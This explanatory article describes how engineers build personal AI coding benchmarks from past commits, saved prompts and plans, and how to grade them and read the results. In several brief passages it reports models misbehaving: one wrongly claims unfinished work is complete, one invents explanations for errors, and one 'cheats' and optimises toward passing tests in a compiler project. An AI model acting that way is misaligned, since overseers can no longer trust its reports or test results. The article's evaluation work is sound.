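# Personal benchmarks built from an engineer's own projects as a measure of AI model capability

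## What a personal benchmark is and what it is asked to show

A personal benchmark is a set of programming tasks that a software engineer takes from their own work and runs on each new AI model. The tasks stay the same, so the engineer can compare new models with older ones. Engineers usually keep one to help them decide whether to switch models, since AI companies release new ones every few weeks. People also cite the results as evidence for the much bigger claim that a model is more or less capable in general.

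A typical case comes from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 within a few weeks of each other. An engineer who writes as velimattiv already had a test ready and published the results that July in *The Northern Summer Frontier Models* (2026).

The test is a single ticket, or work order, from the engineer's own backlog for a login feature that lets a person approve a new device with a one-time code. The engineer's team had already built the feature and put it into use. *Token Price Is the Wrong Number* (velimattiv, 2026) explains that the engineer restores the code to its state just before the feature existed and removes the history so that no model can look up the finished version. Each model then writes the feature from the ticket. The automated reviewer that the team uses for real changes either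 accepts the result for merging into the main code or sends it back with objections. This repeats until the reviewer accepts the result or the attempt is abandoned.

| Model and harness | Review rounds | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 2 | $23.32 | 51 min |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 1 | $39.70 | 72 min |
| Opus 5, Claude Code, self-review off | 1 | $14.49 | 31 min |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 1 | $15.32 | 78 min |
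| Kimi K3, GitHub Copilot | 3 | $19.49 | 121 min |

The two Opus 5 rows average two and three attempts; the others are single attempts.

The *model* here is the trained network, such as Opus 5 or Kimi K3. A model can't open a file or start a program unaided, so it works inside a *harness*, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to work. Claude Code, Kimi Code and GitHub Copilot are all harnesses. The last two rows of the table show why the distinction matters. Both use Kimi K3, with the same token prices and the same reviewer, but the model needed three rounds of review and produced 7,311 lines of changes under Copilot, compared with one round and 2,428 lines under Kimi Code. velimattiv attributes most of the gap to two harness settings: how much text the model can hold at once, and whether it keeps its memory of the session between a review and the fix. Each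 harness was tried only once, so some of the gap may be luck.

A *task* is one piece of work with a fixed starting state and a way to grade the result. Here, the ticket, the restored code and the review make up one task. A *run* is one attempt at a task by one model. The *grader* is whatever determines whether the answer is good. Here it is another language model, but it could also be a suite of automated tests, a written rubric or the owner's own judgment. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks, or of runs, that the grader accepts. The reviewer eventually accepted every run in velimattiv's published chart, so every model has a pass rate of 100% and the models can be compared only on cost, time and rounds of review.

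Writers use different terms for the same things. Simon Willison, a software developer who worked on a small tool for running tests of this kind, reports in *smevals* (2026) that finding the vocabulary took longer than any other part of the project. In that tool, an "eval" is the whole collection of tasks, and a "config" is the model together with whatever else is being tested, such as its instructions or harness. Grouping these together is sensible because a score always applies to the combination.

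### Where the practice came from

The best-known early example dates from 19 February 2024, when the security researcher Nicholas Carlini released nearly 100 tests drawn from real conversations with language models. Some came from research code and others from pointless programming done for fun. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) lists tasks such as rewriting a Python function in faster C, explaining compressed JavaScript and turning English sentences into database queries. Carlini chose not to use clever prompts, citing laziness and a wish to just type the question and get the right answer, but acknowledged that careful prompting is probably right for academic benchmarks.

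In April 2025 the engineer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, took Carlini's collection as proof that the idea could work and urged everyone who codes with AI to build their own. *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* suggests an easy way to do this, which is to save a task when a leading model fails at it during ordinary work. When a new model appears, running the saved tasks costs a few dollars and shows whether it should become the "daily driver". Yang also wanted to use the benchmark to test whether edits to a model's standing instructions had any effect.

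By 2026 whole teams were also building benchmarks from their own projects. The health company Fullscript built 36 tasks from the history of a service that interprets laboratory results. The team wanted to know which combination of model, add-ons and harness was most useful per dollar on that one codebase without breaking its safety rules, rather than "which model is smartest?" That question suits an individual engineer equally well.

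### Why engineers distrust public scores

Public benchmarks already exist for this, and AI companies publish the results with every release. The most cited belong to the SWE-bench family. Each task comes from a real change to a software project. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the change. *Hidden tests*, automated checks that the model cannot see while it works, then determine whether its solution passes.

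Two of these benchmarks lost OpenAI's backing within five months. The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI helped clean up in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That rate does not describe the whole set, because OpenAI selected tasks that had given o3 trouble. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. Arguably worse, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the official solutions from memory, because the projects are public and had ended up in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

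That recommendation lasted until July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

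The flaws can lower or raise scores. Correct work fails when hidden tests require details that the description never mentions, or when the description omits a requirement or is misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two. Other tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. The top score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed broken tasks that make up roughly a tenth of the benchmark.

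OpenAI is not a neutral party here. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that week. Still, the company was withdrawing its own advice, and anyone can check an example like the two spaces.

According to OpenAI, programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, and such tests are often too narrow to judge a different but equally good solution. A personal benchmark made from old commits has the same problem, but its owner has a better chance of catching it because they know what the ticket meant. Private code is also less likely to have reached the training data.

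Some complaints about public scores would hold even if an audit found nothing wrong with them. ezyang objects that the popular benchmarks of early 2025 consisted largely of contest problems, teaching exercises and bug fixes, which are a small part of what people want from a model. velimattiv asks what an engineering team should do with the knowledge that one model scores 83% and another 81%. The published scores may also not be comparable with each other. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that a reader who trusted the published figures in September 2026 would have ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 above GPT-6 for coding, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie adds that companies often release such figures with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools used.

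The engineer Dan Luu argues in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that a single summary score can guide a user only if two conditions are both met: the tasks match the user's own work in kind and proportion, and the user has to use one model for everything. Neither is true of most people. A personal benchmark is meant to meet the first condition.

### Reliability, validity and the ceiling effect

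Whether a personal benchmark succeeds depends partly on its *reliability*, which is how closely a measurement repeats when nothing real has changed. If you step on a bathroom scale twice in a minute and the readings differ by three kilos, the scale is unreliable. Benchmarks of language models have this problem because the same model does the same task differently each time. velimattiv uses 38 hidden tests to grade a second task, which is also a feature from past work. One newly released model passed 11 of them in one run and 31 in another. An engineer who ran the task only once might have dismissed the model or switched to it, depending on which result they got.

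*Validity* is whether a measurement supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A bathroom scale can repeat to the gram and still be useless for measuring fitness. velimattiv's second task has this problem. In one comparison, Opus passed 30 of the 38 hidden tests, GPT-5.5 passed 18 and Sonnet passed 16, yet the automated reviewer accepted all three after a single round. The reviewer's acceptance is a fair measure of what gets through the team's process but a poor measure of whether the code is correct.

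In April 2025 the AI researcher Andrew Ng gave a test of validity, which Willison (2025) quoted. If a skilled human judge finds one system significantly better than another, it should score significantly higher, and if the judge finds them about equal, their scores should be close. When the scores don't match the judge's view, Ng would fix the test. Luu found such a mismatch with a small benchmark that asked for a program to play a board game. Claude Opus did substantially better on it than the GPT models, but when Luu set out to build a really strong player, over many steps and with guidance, GPT seemed to do better because Opus kept inventing explanations for things that had gone wrong. A task can therefore look just like the owner's work and still rank the models in the wrong order for that work.

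The third idea is the *ceiling effect*, which occurs when everyone scores at or near the maximum and the test can no longer measure real differences between them. A times-table quiz given to a room of adults would not identify the mathematician among them. velimattiv's login ticket shows the same effect. The engineer found Kimi K3 more capable than its predecessor, K2.7, in everyday work, but both models' solutions to the ticket were accepted in the first round, and the only difference the benchmark recorded was that K3 cost about a quarter more. Hamel Husain, a consultant on AI evaluation whom Willison quoted in July 2025, suggests that anyone passing 100% of their own tests has probably made them too easy, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative.

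### Two claims that one result can serve

If a new model comes out ahead on a personal benchmark that is reliable and hard enough, the benchmark's owner might conclude either that the model is better for their work or that it is more capable. The first conclusion is about the owner's particular tasks, and should take price, speed and harness into account. The second is about what the model can do across many kinds of work, including kinds the owner never does.

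One model can be better for an engineer's work while another is more capable overall. The research group Epoch AI combines many public benchmarks into one index of general capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. An engineer with twenty saved tasks from a database library might find that Fable consistently passes 18 and Astra 15. The engineer would be right that Fable is better for their work but wrong, at least by Epoch's index, to conclude that it is more capable overall. Astra's record score in mathematics helps put it ahead on that index, and no number of repeat runs would reveal that advantage because the engineer's tasks contain almost no mathematics.

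The next generation of models followed the same pattern. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested new models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design and biology to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Whether one model is "more capable" than another therefore always depends on which fields someone chose to include and how much weight they gave each one. An engineer's private tasks are another such choice, with nearly all the weight on a single codebase.

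Price can also make a model the better choice even if it isn't more capable. In Fullscript's first comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 22 of the 36 tasks at $3.91 a run, and Opus 4.8 solved 21 at $8.92. The team made Sonnet its default. This was reasonable because the quality was about equal and Sonnet cost less than half as much, so the choice hardly depended on which model was a task or two ahead. The result didn't prove that Sonnet was more capable, and when the team repeated the test with the add-ons switched off, Opus led by 26 to 24.

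Memorization is acceptable in a benchmark used to choose an assistant, but it invalidates one used to judge capability. Carlini did not care whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorized it from someone else's identical question, since the right answer is just as useful either way. But a memorized answer does not help with the next problem, which is why OpenAI treated memorized solutions as a reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified. Carlini said the collection was not a good benchmark of general ability and called it "a benchmark for me".

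A model can also lead every general ranking and still not be good enough for a particular job. Epoch AI tried models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard, including the two that by then topped Epoch's own capability index.

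## Turning code history and planning documents into test tasks

Engineers make tasks for a personal benchmark in four main ways. They replay an old change to their code, save a request that a model got wrong, reuse a planning document, or give each new generation of models the same large project. In each case, they have to set the starting point, write the instructions and decide what counts as success.

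### Replaying a past commit

A *commit* is a saved change to a project's code, and a years-old project may have thousands of them. Each one records the code before and after a person solved a problem. An engineer can restore the earlier version, describe the problem to a model and check the model's solution with tests that the original solution passes.

Some commits make better test tasks than others. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* that the software company Databricks picked recent changes that people had written themselves, that had good tests and that touched only a few parts of the code. Very small changes make poor tasks because almost every model can do them. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that builds benchmarks from the company's own commits. On a trial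 set limited to single-file changes of up to five lines, all four models passed between 91% and 95% of the tasks.

Tasks built from larger code changes can separate models better. On one of Meta's sets, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. After the agent replaced most of the tasks with changes that covered three to six files and at least 50 lines, Opus passed 67% and Sonnet 59%. The wider gap is weak evidence that Opus is better, because the agent's job was to keep revising each set until the supposedly stronger model came out ahead. Meta's team then tried the finished benchmarks on models and settings that hadn't been used to build them, and the newer model or higher setting usually won. Without that second test, an engineer who swaps tasks until the expected model wins hasn't learned which model is better.

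After choosing a commit, the engineer restores the code to its state just before the change. Old code often needs old versions of the libraries it depends on, so ezyang suggests using lockfiles, which record the exact version of each library. Restoring old code is harder at very large companies. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark at Meta, where the search tools cover only the current code and old compilers expire. That benchmark uses today's code with the one change removed, which works until later changes depend on the removed one. In either case, the model's copy must leave out the project's later history, as with velimattiv's login ticket.

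The engineer then writes the *brief*, the problem description that the model will see. The original commit message is a bad brief because it usually describes the solution. The Databricks team rewrote each description to state only the goal and any constraints. They even cut explanations of why a bug fix was right, because these made the task too easy.

An engineer can also cut too much from the brief. Shahidi and colleagues had three engineers check 58 of their grader's verdicts, and the engineers judged five to be wrong. In all five, the grader had failed a model for missing details that the description never gave, such as the values a setting could take. A good brief therefore states everything the tests require without explaining how to implement it. An engineer can check this by going through the tests line by line and identifying where a model could have learned each requirement, either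 from the brief or from the code.

Finally, the engineer hides the tests and checks that they work. Fullscript accepts a coding task only if its hidden test fails on the restored code and passes once someone applies the known fix. The team also submits an empty patch, which changes nothing, and the grader has to reject it.

The empty patch catches a problem that Jha and colleagues ran into. Some of their tests failed on the old code only because the machine running them had a fault. The same tests passed later, so they looked like good tests of the fix, but a model that did nothing would have passed them too. The team now runs each test three times on the old code and counts only the third result, because the first two runs often fail while the machine is still setting up.

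Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, tried a similar trick on a large company benchmark by submitting answers that only repeated the instructions. Some graders gave credit for this, and one gave full marks because it searched for words that were already in the prompt.

Tests can also be too strict, as many were in SWE-Bench Pro. At Databricks, one test required an exact piece of text, so the team rewrote it by hand to check the program's behavior instead.

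### Fullscript's 36 tasks

Fullscript's August 2026 task set combines these steps. Another system relies on the exact format of the output from the company's lab-results service, so a change to the service can cause harm outside it. The team sorted six months of commits by the part of the service they touched and used the breakdown to decide how many tasks of each kind to include.

The tasks fall into eight families. Five, with 23 tasks in total, involve writing code: safety rules, recommendation logic, data formats, the quality of prompts and evaluations, and infrastructure. Safety rules and recommendation logic are the largest, with eight and six tasks. Data formats got more weight than the commits alone would justify, because a mistake there can break the other system without anyone noticing. The other three families, with 13 tasks in total, are code review, questions about where things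 are in the project, and design planning. Fullscript included these because much of developers' work never shows up as a code change.

Within the coding tasks, Fullscript distinguishes "coverage" tasks from "boundary" tasks. Coverage tasks are the small routine changes that make up most of the job. Each boundary task contains a trap, such as a rule that applies across the whole service or an interface that a reasonable-looking fix can miss. The coverage tasks make the set resemble real work, but they show little difference between models. In Fullscript's first comparison, all three Claude models solved every recommendation-logic task. An average over the whole set therefore mostly reflects routine work, which is useful for choosing a model for everyday use. Scores on the boundary tasks alone are more useful for seeing what a stronger model adds.

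Fullscript stores each task in two parts. The model receives the brief, a description of what to deliver, the material it may consult and the standing instructions that any developer on the project would have. The grader receives the known fix, the hidden tests, checks on data formats and a list of findings a good answer should include. It gives a yes-or-no verdict and a score out of 100 for how much of the work an engineer could keep.

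One person doesn't need 36 tasks or eight families. They could sort their last six months of commits into three or four kinds of work, take two or three ordinary commits from each, and add a few that caused trouble at the time. The two halves and the empty patch take almost no effort to copy. The tasks without code take more work, since someone has to write a checklist of expected findings for each one.

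sjarmak's free tool *codeprobe* can automate some of this work. It searches a project's merged changes, turns them into tasks and runs each one in an isolated copy of the code, as many times as the owner asks. It checks solutions with the tests that the original change touched, but Jarmak warns that passing them doesn't certify a solution as correct.

Jarmak also calls merged history a selective record. Abandoned work and emergencies may leave no commit, and requiring every task to come with tests favors the best-tested parts of a project. Strict filters can also leave few tasks. Jha and colleagues started with tens of thousands of changes and ended up with 132. An engineer with a few hundred commits may find only a handful ready to use and will probably have to write tests for the rest.

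### Saving a request from ordinary work

A rewritten commit message is tidier than what an engineer would type. Jha and colleagues kept their developers' prompts word for word, and many of these relied on company jargon or on earlier changes that the developer never explained. In one, the developer wrote that "the power search filter is not working properly" and pointed to a file where it does work. In others, developers asked the model to find an existing example and copy its pattern everywhere. A model that does well on tidy descriptions might still struggle with prompts like these, which is a good reason to save the original request.

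Carlini did this with the 2024 collection, and wrote a small language for turning a request into an automatic test. The simplest test fits on one line:

`"Write hello world in python" >> LLMRun() >> PythonRun() >> SubstringEvaluator("hello world")`

The symbol `>>` means "and then do". The line sends the request to the model, runs the Python code it returns, and checks whether the output contains "hello world". Willison explains that the language is ordinary Python underneath. Carlini redefined `>>` so that text on the left can feed into a command on the right.

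Longer chains work the same way. In one test, the model has to write a C program that draws an American flag as an image file. The chain first extracts the code from the model's reply, since models tend to surround code with explanation. It then compiles and runs the program in an isolated environment, shows the picture to a second model that can read images, and asks which flag it is. The test passes if the answer contains "United States" or "USA".

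The check would probably pass a flag with the wrong number of stripes. That hardly matters here, because Carlini wanted a short program that produces a valid image, for a possible entry in a programming contest. Someone who needed an accurate flag would need a stricter check.

The language can also handle tasks with several steps, such as setting up a code repository. The test runs each command the model suggests and shows it the result, repeating until a check confirms that the repository is set up or the model has used four commands.

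Some of Carlini's real requests depended too much on their context to be checked automatically, so Carlini replaced each with a new question that kept only the core problem. This removes the surrounding project, which may have been the hard part.

Yang built on Carlini's framework and saves only tasks that a leading model has failed. Yang expected the model to succeed at these tasks, so their difficulty is about right. The check is also easier to write, because Yang has already noticed what is wrong with the model's answer and only needs to test for that fault. Yang then looks for a model or wording that does pass, because a test that nothing can pass may be broken.

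One of Yang's tasks began as an attempt to convert a recording of a terminal session into a series of plain-text frames. A program called agg could only turn such recordings into animated images, so Yang gave a model agg's source code and asked for a version that produced text. The result didn't divide the recording into frames quite the way agg does. Yang fixed this by explaining agg's method in the prompt, but thought a good model should work it out from the code, so the saved task leaves the explanation out. If models start to pass, Yang can make the task harder by removing agg's source code as well.

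Under Yang's rule, the owner's current model has failed every task in the collection at least once, and some of those failures were bad luck. Yang mentions that running the same prompt again can produce a pass. If a new model passes a third of the saved tasks, it may be no better than the old model, which might also pass a third on a second try. The owner has to rerun the old model alongside the new one before concluding that the new one is better.

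Most of Yang's requests concern an existing project, and few of those fit on one line. Yang suggests recording which commit the code was at when the request was made, so that a new model can start from the same code. The test then replays a commit, with the engineer's original words as the task description.

Yang also suggests saving the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong and letting a new model continue from there. If the old model kept adding code that hides errors, for example, a simple check can show whether the new model does too. However, the saved conversation is full of the old model's choices, and a different model might never have reached that point. Yang therefore thinks saved conversations work best for testing changes to the instructions while keeping the model the same.

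Even test tasks that use a developer's prompts word for word leave out most of the back-and-forth. Jha and colleagues used only conversations in which the developer wrote a single prompt, and dropped any change that took more than one conversation. They also dropped requests that tests can't grade, such as explaining code or adjusting how a page looks.

### Writing, criticizing and carrying out plans

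Engineers do a lot of work before there is any code to test. They decide what to build, write a plan and ask colleagues to find problems with it. An old planning document can become a task in which the model writes a plan, criticizes one or carries one out. If the model carries out a plan, automatic tests can check the resulting code. Grading a written plan or a critique requires a rubric or a list of points that a good answer should contain. Fullscript uses a hidden list for its design-planning tasks, and an answer fails if it misses any point marked as critical.

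Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) starts with a plan and ends with a rewritten system. Every is a media company that also makes software, including a document editor called Proof. People created more than 4,000 documents in Proof after its launch, but it kept crashing and locking them out of their work, partly because several parts of the system could each change what counted as the current document.

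The task begins with Proof's code from 17 March 2026 and notes from an outage. Every put these in a new repository with no link to the later fixes and barred the models from searching the web. The opening prompt is much less polite than a normal specification. It calls the code "vibecoded slop", asks how someone would structure the system if they started from scratch, and ends by requesting a plan. Further instructions push the model to build what it has planned.

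Every scores the result out of 100. The points for each model in June 2026 were as follows.

| What the rubric rewards | Maximum | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear governing rule and a good plan | 20 | 17 | 15 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| A smaller, simpler system | 25 | 24 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| Every kind of edit goes through the new system | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
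| No leftovers of the old system, no unfinished parts | 17 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Evidence that it works and that old bugs stay fixed | 25 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Documents survive restarts and cleanup | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 63 | 62.5 | 33.5 |

Fable 5 scored between two senior engineers, whose rewrites of the same code scored 89 and 96. This is impressive, but Every used the two human rewrites to calibrate the rubric, so the scale may favor the way those engineers think. Each model also had only one official run, and Fable 5 ran at a higher effort setting than the others. The totals are more reliable than the models' points for each part in the rows above, which Every reconstructed afterwards to fit the totals because the original graders' worksheets were never published.

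GPT-5.5's total is the hardest to interpret because GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Claude Opus 4.7 had written. Its 16.5 points for planning therefore don't measure how well GPT-5.5 plans. Oddly, that score is higher than the 12.5 points Opus 4.7 earned for planning in its own run.

Without the planning points, GPT-5.5 scored 46 out of 80 and Opus 4.7 scored 21. If both worked from the same plan, the plan was good enough to support a decent rewrite and Opus 4.7 mostly failed to carry it out. But the models also received different follow-up instructions. Someone challenged GPT-5.5 twice over work it had wrongly described as complete, while Opus 4.7 needed what Every calls "operator babysitting". An engineer who saw only the scores of 62.5 and 33.5 would conclude that GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as good, but could not tell whether to use it for planning, coding or both.

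Scoring the plan and the code separately, with every model building from the same plan, would have been clearer. Kilo, which makes a coding agent, describes a test like this from June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 vs GPT-5.5*. It asked both models to plan a service that switches on a new feature for a chosen percentage of users. The difficulty is that a user who has the feature at 20% must still have it at 40%, without the service storing a record of who has it.

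Both plans solved this by using a formula to assign each user to one of 10,000 numbered buckets and switching on the buckets below a cutoff. Kilo, which had set its scoring criteria in advance, gave Fable 5's plan 9.1 and GPT-5.5's plan 8.3. GPT-5.5's plan was more than three times as long, but it left several decisions to whoever would build the service. Fable 5's plan made those decisions and gave reasons for them.

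Kilo then had both models build the service from Fable 5's plan. Both services passed all 15 of Kilo's checks, and in a test with 100 users they switched the feature on for the same people. The build cost $6.30 with GPT-5.5 and $16.66 with Fable 5. An engineer with similar work could reasonably plan with Fable 5 and build with GPT-5.5, as Kilo recommends.

Kilo has an interest in that conclusion, since its product lets users switch models between the two stages. Also, nobody built a service from GPT-5.5's plan. Such a service might have passed all 15 checks too, in which case the better plan made no practical difference. Finding out would require having each model build from each plan.

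A plan also can't help if the model doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then work through the task one step at a time. On SWE-bench Verified, the models completed all the planned steps in order in only 12% to 25% of their attempts, and longer plans generally fared worse. Software that forced the models to keep to the structure of their plans raised the success rate on that benchmark from 36% to 44%.

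Kilo's two models followed plans much more closely. GPT-5.5 even followed Fable 5's plan on a point where its own plan had differed. Stronger models or an easier task may explain the difference. A benchmark that includes planning should record how good the plan was, whether the model followed it and whether the code works.

### Giving each generation the same large project

An engineer can also set one enormous task, rather than many small ones, and see how far each new model gets. Carlini, who moved to Anthropic in 2025, has done this with a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, his February 2026 post for the company, confirms that he used the project as a benchmark "across the entire Claude 4 model series".

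The specification required a C compiler written from scratch with no outside components. It had to compile Linux, support several kinds of processor, and be compatible with GCC, the standard free compiler. Carlini specified a few design points and left the rest to the models.

Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any big real program. Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

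That is a big change within one series of models, and a set of small pass-or-fail tasks might not have shown it so clearly. But it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the models. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and tools around Opus 4.6, and kept improving them. When all 16 copies got stuck on the same bug in Linux, for example, Carlini built a system that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only some of the files with the new compiler, so that each copy could look for a different bug. The post doesn't give the budget, number of attempts or tools used for the earlier models. The comparison therefore supports the claim that later models got much further when Carlini used them, but it can't show how far Opus 4.5 would have got with the same tools and $20,000.

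The milestones come with caveats. On one of the three kinds of processor, the compiler relies on GCC for an early stage of booting Linux, because its own version of that code came out at more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini says that Claude "cheats" here. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and compared it to the work of a strong team of undergraduates. In a passage that Willison quotes, Lattner adds that several design choices suggest "optimization toward passing tests" rather than general solutions. In a very large project, as in a small one, the model can end up working toward whatever the tests measure.

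Carlini describes the project as a capability benchmark, meant to find what models can barely do. Most engineers can't use it to choose a model, because few need a C compiler or have $20,000 to spend on a test. An engineer could run a cheaper version on a project they know well, giving each model the same specification, harness and spending limit. They would write down milestones beforehand, such as "starts", "passes the old tests" and "handles last year's data", and record the furthest one each model reaches.

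### One commit and one plan as complete tasks

The following examples are invented. They concern a small program that copies photographs from a camera card to a computer and names each file after the time on the camera's clock.

On the night the clocks go back, two photographs taken an hour apart can have the same time. The program gives them the same name, so the second overwrites the first. The developer fixed this in a commit with the message "If name is taken, compare contents and add suffix if different". To turn the commit into a task, the developer prepares four things:

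- The starting point is the code just before the fix, in a new repository with no history and with a lockfile for its libraries.
- The brief reads: "Two photographs from the night the clocks went back became one file after import. Imports must never lose a photograph. Photographs that already import correctly must keep their current names."
- The hidden tests check that two different photographs with the same time both survive, that importing the same card twice creates no duplicates, and that an ordinary photograph keeps its usual name.
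- The answer key is the original fix, which the model never sees.

An obvious solution, adding a number whenever a name is already in use, fails the second test. It saves both photographs, but anyone who imports the same card twice will get a second copy of everything. The brief doesn't mention repeated imports, but a careful model can learn from the project's help file that they are supposed to be safe.

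Before using the task, the developer runs the tests on the old code, where the first should fail and the other two should pass. With the original fix, all three should pass. The developer also checks that the grader rejects an empty patch and the obvious wrong solution. The original test required a file name ending in "_2", so the developer changes it to compare the photographs themselves, which lets a model choose a different suffix.

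The original job began when a user wrote that some pictures were gone. It took the developer an evening and several messages to work out that the clocks caused the problem, but the brief includes that diagnosis, so the model doesn't have to find it. The task also ends when the tests pass, so it can't show whether the suffixes cause trouble a year later, when the developer adds photo albums.

Suppose the developer once wrote a two-page plan for letting two computers share one photo library, and discovered two serious faults only after building it: a photo deleted on one computer came back from the other, and an interrupted copy left a damaged file. The old plan is useful because the developer now knows what a good critic should have noticed. It can become three tasks, each with its own score.

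| The model's job | What the model gets | What the grader has |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | The code from before the work began and a paragraph of goals | A rubric covering deletion, interrupted copies, conflicting edits and how to undo a failed upgrade |
| Criticize a plan | The same code and the original plan | The two serious faults, which the model must find, three minor ones, and a penalty for false alarms |
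| Carry out a plan | The same code and a corrected plan, identical for every model | Ten checks on the finished program and a list of the plan's steps |

The developer writes the rubric before seeing any model's plan. They could store the tasks in the folder layout from Codefi's *MyBench*, which has separate places for the prompt, input files, expected results, traps and scoring guide. In MyBench, an AI agent interviews someone about their work for about 45 minutes and writes three to five tasks for them. This may help people who have no usable commits or plans, though they would need to check that the files the agent makes up look like their real ones.

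The paragraph of goals is much clearer than anything the developer had at the time. At first it wasn't obvious whether the two computers should share a library or one should back up the other. The developer settled that by talking to the program's other user, and changed course after trying a rough version. A model given the finished paragraph doesn't have to find out what the users need. In the third task it has to follow the corrected plan even if it finds a better one, which a good colleague would point out. None of the ten checks covers the next two years, when the developer had to keep the shared library working through three operating system updates.

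## Grading the work

A model could pass all three of the photo program's hidden tests and still do a poor job. It might rewrite most of the import code to fix one small fault, or add a setting that nobody asked for. The developer would probably reject either change. A score therefore depends on the grader as well as the model, and changing the grader can change which model ranks first.

Engineers mostly choose from four kinds of grader, and often combine them.

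| Grader | What it takes in | What it puts out | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The finished code | Pass or fail for each test | They reject good solutions that differ from the original, or check too little and accept bad ones |
| Written rubric | The work and a list of criteria, which a person or a model applies | A verdict or points for each criterion | Vague criteria mean different things to different readers, and good work the author didn't foresee earns nothing |
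| Model judge | The task, the work and usually a rubric or the known fix | A verdict or score, often with reasons | It misses errors it would make itself, and may judge the same work differently the next time |
| The owner | The work, plus everything they know about the project | A decision such as "I'd merge this" | Their standards drift, and they expect some models to do better than others |

The table omits the model's own report because it is nearly worthless as a grade. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each task five times. GPT-5 submitted a solution every time, but only 44% of its runs passed the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted one only 70% of the time, yet 50% of its runs passed. Counting submissions would have ranked GPT-5 higher, even though it passed less often. More runs wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because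 on 19 of the 50 tasks GPT-5 submitted a solution all five times and failed every time.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests take almost no effort to rerun and apply the same standard to every model. But they check only what someone thought to test, so they usually cover the code's behavior but rarely how easy it is to maintain.

In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. SWE-bench Verified takes tasks from all three of these open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Most of these changes had passed the hidden tests. METR asked the maintainers to review them as they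 would any others, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one.

METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so even experts reviewing code for their own project grade inconsistently. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

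After that adjustment, the models still scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

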